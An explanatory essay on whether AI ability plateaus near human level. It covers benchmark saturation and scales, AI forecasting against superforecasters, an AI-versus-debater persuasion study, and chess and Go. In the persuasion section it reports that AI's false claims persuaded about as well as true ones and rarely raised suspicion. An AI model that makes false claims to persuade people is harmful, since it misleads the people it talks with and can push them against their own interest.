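ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to Chollet's original ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, tried it on people before releasing it in 2025. At least two people solved each puzzle, and the average tester scored about 60%. In December 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) listed GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% as the best score, based on the developers' own figures. Nine months later, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gave scores of 95% for Astra and 90% for Fable 5.1. The best models had gone from just below the average tester to far above, leaving little room for the test to measure further improvement.

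Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, written by experts in more than a hundred subjects. The best score in Buntz's comparison was 41%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By September 2026, Journal du Net reported scores of 65% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for Astra, but both models could use tools, which may account for some of the rise. These scores can't be compared with an ordinary human score, because nobody knows all the subjects. The highest score a model could get by answering correctly is also uncertain. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research, though a later review by the exam's creators gave a lower figure.

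Astra led by 5 points on the puzzles, and Fable led by 7.8 points on the exam. By the formula above, Astra's smaller lead reflects a larger difference in ability, about 0.75 units compared with 0.33 for Fable's, because each point is harder to gain near the top of a test.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A computer checks each solution by running tests withheld from the model. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 80% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. Models from three rival companies were within five percentage points of each other, which looks like good evidence of convergence.

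Two months later OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score about 84%, so the three models may have scored close together because they were all near the highest score the test allowed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score above 84% might show memory rather than skill.

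Developers have since moved on to other tests. Mowshowitz lists nine benchmarks from the graphs OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and they include none of the six in Buntz's table from eleven months earlier. Scores on the newer tests are still rising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done by typing commands into a computer. Companies choose which results to announce, so these gains are probably larger than the average across all tests.

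### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model as it plays. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the higher score, but the foundation treats the lower one as the fair basis for comparing companies.

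The same model produced both results, so a score measures the model and its setup together. A standard harness is the right choice for comparing two models, but finding out what a model can achieve calls for the best harness available. A model could stay at 60% indefinitely because its setup keeps track of a long game poorly, and that ceiling could be mistaken for the limit of its intelligence.

A score also leaves out how long the model took. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes.

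Combined indexes also depend on their makers' choices. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice within a week in September 2026. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version and by 57 to 55 on the second, and they tied at 53 on the third. The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had dropped a science test on which scores had levelled off and added harder tests, including some in command-line work and office automation, where Astra is strong. On the third version, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

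### Joining tests of different difficulty

The ECI deals with the levelling off of single tests by linking many of them. It adds one term to the earlier formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of ability.

To see how the linking works, suppose every slope is 1 and an old test has difficulty 0. Model A scores 88% on it, so A's ability is about 2. A also scores 27% on a new test, so the new test's difficulty is about 3. Model B takes only the new test and scores 73%, so B's ability is about 4. B is therefore about 2 units better than A and would score about 98% on the old test, which it never took. Epoch AI's software does this for all models and benchmarks at once by finding the values that best fit the whole table of scores. The version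 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and everything else follows from those two. Epoch AI gives these values for some of the models that set records:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
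| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that the record score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later estimate, which starts from the first reasoning models in September 2024, is 14 points a year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which was 16 points above GPT-5, released thirteen months earlier, so the index had not begun to flatten. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

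Short pauses in the index are weak evidence of a ceiling. The record rose by less than a point between late April and the end of August 2026, which could have been mistaken for one. Apparent changes of speed are also unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method for detecting acceleration on simulated data that contained none, and the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A search for a slowdown would probably produce false alarms as well.

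The index is also less precise at the top. The interval is about 3 points wide for o1 and more than 6 for Fable 5. This is partly because Fable 5 is further from the two fixed models, and partly because fewer tests are hard enough to be informative about the best models. New tests don't help much at first, because almost every model fails them and the software can't distinguish a very hard test from an impossible one.

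### Models that outgrow the longest tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The method is again item response theory, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. METR estimates horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other organisations have since estimated a doubling time closer to four months.

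METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the best models now complete so many of them that few are left to measure further progress. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

Suppose, for example, that the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and that a model's chance of success is 1/(1 + length/horizon). A model that completes seven of the ten then has a horizon of 37 hours. With eight it has 64 hours, and with nine it has 144, so one more success can double the result. METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but skilled people would have to spend weeks on each one to time it.

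So METR's measurements stop where they would be most useful for judging a ceiling. They show that time horizons grew fast until early 2026, but they can't show whether growth has slowed since then.

### A straight line without a unit

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024 while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, though both describe much the same progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the index predicts time horizons well, with each one-unit rise on its original scale (about 24 points on today's scale) corresponding to a horizon about 40 times as long. Which curve shows the real growth of ability?

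This question may have no answer, because ability, unlike size, has no natural unit. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points above Opus 4.5 on the ECI, which is about four months of ordinary progress. METR estimates its time horizon at 719 minutes, up from 293 for Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. Few people would accept that, but the measurements don't rule it out.

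Even on one test, whether progress seems to speed up can depend on the unit used. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness were 0.5% in March, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in early September. The average monthly gain more than tripled between the two periods, from about 7 percentage points to about 24. Converted into units of ability with the earlier formula, the gain was about one unit a month in both periods.

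Suppose that ability has a maximum of 10 and that each year's best system closes half of the remaining distance, giving 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.4. An index that counts the halvings will go 1, 2, 3, 4. It rises in a straight line and ranks every system correctly, even though ability levels off. The ECI's straight line therefore can't disprove Chollet's comparison with a ball that is already nearly round. Likewise, a bend in the line would not prove that ability had stopped growing.

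The choice of tests can also change the slope of the trend. Test makers aim for questions that separate current models, and Epoch AI looks for benchmarks on which scores have not yet levelled off. Around 2024, many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared, at about the time developers began to train models for those skills. The index has risen faster since then, which may reflect better models, tests that suit them better, or both. METR's time horizons also grew faster that year, but METR links short tasks to long ones in a similar way, so its results don't give fully independent support.

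### What survives without a unit

Stretching or squeezing a test's scale doesn't change which system is ahead. If a system solves problems that every earlier system failed under the same conditions, then ability on that kind of problem had not reached its limit with the earlier systems. This is true whatever the shape of the curve. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7% rules out a ceiling at the level of the models of March 2026, at least for unfamiliar games. But the problems must be new to the system, since a model can repeat an answer that it saw in training. Artificial Analysis has raised the share of secret tests in its index from 20% to 45% for this reason. One success in hundreds of attempts may also be luck.

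The ARC tests have a more serious limitation here. The foundation chose items that people can solve, so a perfect score shows that an AI system has caught up with people, but not whether it can go further. To test whether intelligence levels off not far above human level, we need items that the best people find very hard or have never solved, such as the research problems in mathematics that AI systems have begun to solve.

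### What a ceiling on ability would look like

Scores would follow a different pattern if ability itself had levelled off. Suppose that three generations of systems have abilities of 4, 6 and 8. They would score as follows on tests of increasing difficulty:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 5 | Difficulty 7 | Difficulty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 4 | 98.2% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Ability 6 | 99.8% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.8% |
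| Ability 8 | 99.97% | 95.3% | 73.1% | 11.9% |

Now suppose that 6 is the maximum. The third generation and every later one would repeat the second row. The two cases look the same on the easiest test, but on the test of difficulty 7, scores would stay at about 27%. Systems from different companies would get the same score, apart from luck. New tests would no longer go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a few years.

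The scores from 2026 do not look like this. The leading systems have similar scores, as step 3 of the argument predicts, but those scores are rising together, and tests that are hard one year become easy by the next. Rao's argument also implies that similar training could keep rivals close together without any ceiling.

If scores on hard tests stopped rising, we would have to rule out other causes before concluding that AI had reached its limit. The remaining items might be faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified, so we would need to check that they have correct answers. Developers might also have exhausted one method of training. Models that don't reason at length before they answer have improved by only about 6 ECI points a year since September 2024, less than half as fast as the overall record. Someone who tested only those models might have concluded that AI was approaching its limit,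 although progress had slowed only for that kind of model.

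## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the ceiling

In April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. AI systems have since matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions and become more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations.

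### The floor of a forecasting score

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

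*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. When *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, the lowest possible average. Someone who says 0.6 averages 0.22. This gap of 0.01 is tiny compared with the effect of luck, since the perfect forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The gap would be as large as its margin of error only after about 320 independent questions of this kind.

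The floor also depends on what the forecaster can find out. If better data split these events evenly into two groups, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, the floor would be the average of 0.0475 and 0.2475, or 0.1475. Those data would lower the best possible score by 0.0625, more than six times what the second forecaster would gain by correcting 0.6 to 0.7.

Nobody observes *p*, but disagreement between forecasters sets a minimum on their avoidable error. If one says 0.6 and another says 0.8 about the same event, at least one is wrong, and whatever *p* is, their average expected score is at least 0.01 above the floor for someone with their combined knowledge. Agreement proves much less, because forecasters can share a mistake. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the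 other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three may be close to right, or they may all have relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

### ForecastBench

The main comparison of AI with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet or give probabilities on events. Software generates the rest, called "dataset questions", from databases of things like armed conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. The events are all in the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. As Epoch AI explains, the results appear on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The scale is

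index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions)).

The adjustment is needed because the superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024, and later AI systems have answered different questions. After tests in October 2025, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolates the trend and projects parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

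AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a few months early. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems were ahead in preliminary results. The researchers cautioned that the margins of error overlap and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

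Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the comparison sets improving machines against a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Randomised trials have found that teams of forecasters beat individuals, which matters here because Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction was particularly about teams. Good Judgment also doubts that the questions test political judgment, citing one on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A system could excel at such questions without forecasting coups better than people do.

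"Statistically indistinguishable" can also mean that there is too little evidence to detect a difference. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved so far, and that the overall score gives these 57 as much weight as 521 dataset questions. Relative to the market, Cassi's system leads the superforecasters by about 0.005 Brier points. Judging by Dominus's margin of error, superforecasters would have to answer about 740 market questions before it shrank to the size of that lead.

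### Beating the price

ForecastBench gives participants the market's current probability for each market question. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on the index without this probability, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Copying the market's probability would have scored about 70.9. In August 2026 the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi's system was at 76.6.

Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, against the market, and 442 did reliably worse. Once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus describes this as a failure to beat the price given to forecasters in the question, which is a little unfair because the test used the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. By Dominus's figures, 69 of the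 273 leaderboard entries scored higher than they would have by copying the older price, although luck may account for some of these.

The result shows that the 442 could have avoided much of their error by copying the market price. It is weaker evidence about the best systems, because nobody knows how much the market price itself could be improved on. About half the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. If the true probability is 0.97, a forecast of 0.95 loses only 0.0004 points. Averaging over all questions would therefore hide a large advantage on the uncertain ones.

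Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in forecasting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 93% for an event that happens improves a Brier score by only 0.005, so a record of many such decisions would be much stronger evidence.

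### What a tournament shows

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. During the cup, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI victory at 15%.

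One cup is weak evidence about skill. In the spring, the best AI, made by the start-up Preseen, finished third, behind two people. Partway through the summer, it was fortieth, and only two people and two AIs from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such wins as more like "exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head competitions.

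Contests can also reward recklessness. If five independent events each have a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who says 80% every time has the best expected Brier score. One who says 100% every time has a worse expected score, but there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that all five events happen, and then nobody can beat her. In a field of hundreds, the winner may well be someone who took such risks and was lucky. The cup also gives more points to forecasters who stay close to the answer for longer. This favours a machine that can reconsider every question each day, even if its judgment is no better than a person's.

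The cup's results bear on whether AI forecasters are interchangeable. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In a November 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A lead is hard to keep when everyone can build on the same models. The start-up Mantic tries to keep one by giving its system paywalled data.

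Metaculus makes a fairer comparison in FutureEval, where ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the AI systems in the same season, so the comparison doesn't rely on a baseline from 2024. Metaculus pools the Pros' forecasts, separately pools those of the ten best bots, and scores the two teams against each other. The table gives the bots' average score per question, where 0 is a tie. The intervals come from Metaculus, except the last, which is derived from the p-value in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

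| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

When Kapoor and Narayanan made their prediction, the bots were far behind the Pros. By 2026 the gap had almost disappeared, though the best Pros may still be ahead of the best bots. When Wilson ranked Pros and bots individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

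The summer results also show that adding many weaker forecasters can make a team much worse. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08.

### Profits on prediction markets

Some makers of AI forecasters report large profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another start-up, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio there between June and September.

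In the first result, a trader multiplied his money by about 55,000. In a fair market without fees, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, whatever the betting strategy. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. A few of them could therefore do it by luck, and we hear about the winners. Luck is much less plausible if the trader spread his money over many independent bets.

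Even if the profit came from skill, the system may not forecast better than the best people. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI's main advantage is speed and diligence. A good human forecaster may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out the odds, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat his gain, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

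### Ceiling or crossing point

Alexander regards forecasting as a test of the whole dispute. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, that level may be special. If it keeps improving, Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong about forecasting and perhaps about other skills too. In July 2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

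The results so far don't show whether the bots will level off near human level or pass it, because a system that is about to pass human forecasters also has to draw level with them first. Between spring and summer the bots gained one point on the Pros, but by Wilson's figures the margin of error on this change is about seven points either way, so they could have improved considerably or got worse.

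A longer run of ties would also be hard to interpret, because human forecasters already use AI for research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats the company's AI as another professional whose views help him improve his own. If the Pros can see the best systems' predictions, they will stay roughly level with those systems, however good the systems become.

Market prices have a similar problem. On market questions, ForecastBench scores forecasters by how much they improve on the market price. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. If he is right, prices will reflect the best systems' forecasts, and no system will beat them by much. AI systems' lead over the market would then level off even while their forecasts were getting more accurate.

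The published index can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they had made their forecasts in 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the index's scaling, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. An improving AI's score could stay flat for the same reason.

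A better test would compare new AI systems with one that doesn't improve. Researchers could keep an old system unchanged, give it the same news as each new one but no market prices, and compare their Brier scores on the same questions every season. If new systems kept extending their lead over the old one, forecasting ability would still be rising, whatever happened to the gap with people. If the lead stopped growing, researchers would have to check whether systems with different data and methods gave nearly the same probabilities, as they should if all of them were near the lowest achievable Brier score.

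Some evidence already suggests that the floor on forecasting error is lower than today's scores. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters still fail to open some web pages, misapply the rules of probability and place too much confidence in their own reasoning. A system that ties with superforecasters despite these mistakes could presumably beat them without making them, so neither can be at the floor. Differences between people are further evidence. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

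AI may also lower the floor by finding more information. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read election results from Amharic documents that Ethiopia's electoral board had published. A team of people could have done this too, but probably not for every question.

### Questions without a quick answer

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few months. Decision makers more often need to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another, or what the world will be like decades from now.

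A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts think AI has been improving gradually but is still behind the best superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test. The company Cassi disagrees and is confident in its conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. It already sells them to institutions, though those sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

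Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Suppose we ask whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win and then continues. To find out what their victory would cause, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike in every other relevant way. Ten yes-or-no background conditions give 1,024 combinations. No team of people would forecast all of those separately, but an AI could do it at a modest cost. This advantage in quantity helps only if the individual forecasts are good and nobody has left out an important condition.

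No one can rerun an election to check such a forecast, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to see what the change causes. The game is far simpler than the world, but it may show how much less accurate AI is on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

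Long-range forecasts are even harder to test because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Riviere thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. Ideally, researchers would remove everything a model has learned about recent decades and then have it predict them, but instructing it to ignore that information isn't enough.

Forecasts of AI itself have been poor at every level. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year. He lists this among their failures and says that they have underestimated AI every year. A single miss at 5% proves little, and the misses are connected, because anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will get many questions wrong at once. But specialists in AI have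 done better than superforecasters on this subject, so at least some of the superforecasters' error was avoidable, and an AI that tied with them here would not be near the lowest achievable error.

### Persuasion against trained people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers registered their plans in advance, assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether they were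 talking to an AI.

The opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose which issues everyone would argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points over the control group, but AI raised it by 4.6 points more (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). AI also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. When the researchers estimated the effect of each debater and each ordinary member of the public separately, none reliably beat AI.

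The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 returning debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending them, as the debaters did, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

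Speed and volume seem to explain most of AI's advantage in persuasion. Unconstrained, the AI wrote almost 300 words at a time, nearly instantly, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. The slowed version made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

A defender of Kapoor and Narayanan could cite the tie at human speed, since they always granted that people are slow. They also allowed people simple automated tools, and the debaters in this study had very few. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters couldn't send paragraphs prepared in advance. With a good file of such paragraphs, they might have come closer to the AI. But the researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, which suits long messages. It might have won even at human speed with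 a method suited to short ones.

The study also suggests where persuasion by volume would level off. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take more than 110 claims. The AI already sent around 1,900 words per conversation, which take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Three times as many would take about 24 minutes, longer than the typical conversation of 14 minutes. A more intelligent persuader can't make people read faster, though it might still find better arguments or choose the few that matter most to a particular reader.

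Most of the persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether anyone acted against their own interest

None of these policy conversations tests Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing new arguments has not acted against her own interest and may have learned something useful.

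The fourth experiment comes a little closer, because it involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. But, as in Phuong's earlier study, people may be glad to help a charity, and here they could lose at most a pound. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

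It is more worrying that inaccurate claims in the policy conversations were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when a larger share of the claims was false. People who act against their own interest usually do so because they believe something untrue, such as that an investment is safe. An AI that can make many false claims without arousing suspicion therefore has one of the main skills of a swindler. But people have much more reason to check a claim before sending someone their savings than when discussing national policy in a paid survey.

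In a direct test, researchers would offer participants a choice between two payments and reward the persuader for talking them into the smaller one. Nobody the participants cared about would gain from that choice. Researchers could raise the stakes gradually to see whether AI kept its lead as people became more careful. The human opponents should be experienced salespeople or negotiators, whom Hackenburg and colleagues name among the groups that might do better than debaters and canvassers.

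## Mathematics, science and games beyond the best humans

Performance is much easier to compare in games and mathematics than in forecasting or persuasion, because a chess game has a winner and a computer can check a formal proof. If intelligence levelled off near human level, we would expect machines' progress in these fields to have slowed as they caught up with the best people.

### Passing the champions

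On the Elo scale used in chess, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, puts beginners at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to cross that range, an average of about 42 points a year. Deep Blue needed specially built hardware to beat Kasparov in 1997. By 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program Shredder 9 had passed human level on an ordinary processor.

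Chess programs then kept improving. Rating lists now put the best of them, Stockfish, above 3600. Programs earn these ratings mostly by playing each other, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones. If they were, a lead of 700 points would give Stockfish an expected score of 98% against the best human player in history. The standard of the best human play has also risen, because top players learn from the programs. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argue that AI has improved human play.

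Go followed the same course, but progress was faster at the end. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat that version 100–0. Yet even programs far above the best people can have serious weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program using a strategy that another program had discovered.

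The time machines take to cross the range of human ability varies a great deal between tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that machines took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in labelling photographs. Machines did not stop at the level of the champions in any of these games.

### Where the ceiling is

Chess does have a ceiling, which is perfect play. A perfect player always gets the best result it can force from any position. Nobody has proved what that result is from the starting position, but most experts believe it is a draw, and the best programs draw most of their games against each other. When AlphaZero played Stockfish 1,000 times for a 2018 paper, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. In a championship final in early 2021, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero drew 78 games out of 100, even though the organisers had picked openings that favoured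 one side to get more decisive games.

Ratings have to level off near perfect play. Suppose that a program draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. It scores 45%, so the perfect player's lead is

400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) = 35 points.

If the program draws 98% of the games, its lead is only 7 points. Two programs that close to perfection would be interchangeable for anyone who wanted to avoid losing from the normal starting position. The organisers' unbalanced openings act like a harder test, separating programs that would otherwise tie.

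Draws alone don't prove that both players are near the ceiling, since two programs with the same blind spot would also draw. The ceiling is known in English draughts, where Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995, so he was probably close to perfect. The best human chess players are rated hundreds of points below today's programs, so they must be at least that far below the ceiling.

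People using computers have also found the best possible answers to some other problems. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Fourteen months later, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine, researchers had proved that no shorter route exists, so no future AI can find a better one.

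### More computing power, steady gains

In a 2018 post on the CITP Blog, the computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out that the best chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially. He found it plausible that designing better machines would show similar diminishing returns. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50% of chess programs' progress to better hardware and the rest to better algorithms.

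Felten's line is good evidence against a special barrier at human level, because it passes the human champion's level without bending. Returns to computing power were falling long before that point and continued at about the same rate after it.

Whether they were falling at all depends partly on the scale. Gaining 120 Elo points doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent, where odds are the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore doubles its odds every three years, which is exponential growth.

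The benefit of extra rating points in chess also depends on the opponent, and it has levelled off against people but not against other machines. A program that already scores 98% against the human champion would score about 99% with another 120 points. Against an equally strong program, the same 120 points would raise its score from 50% to 67%.

### From known answers to open problems

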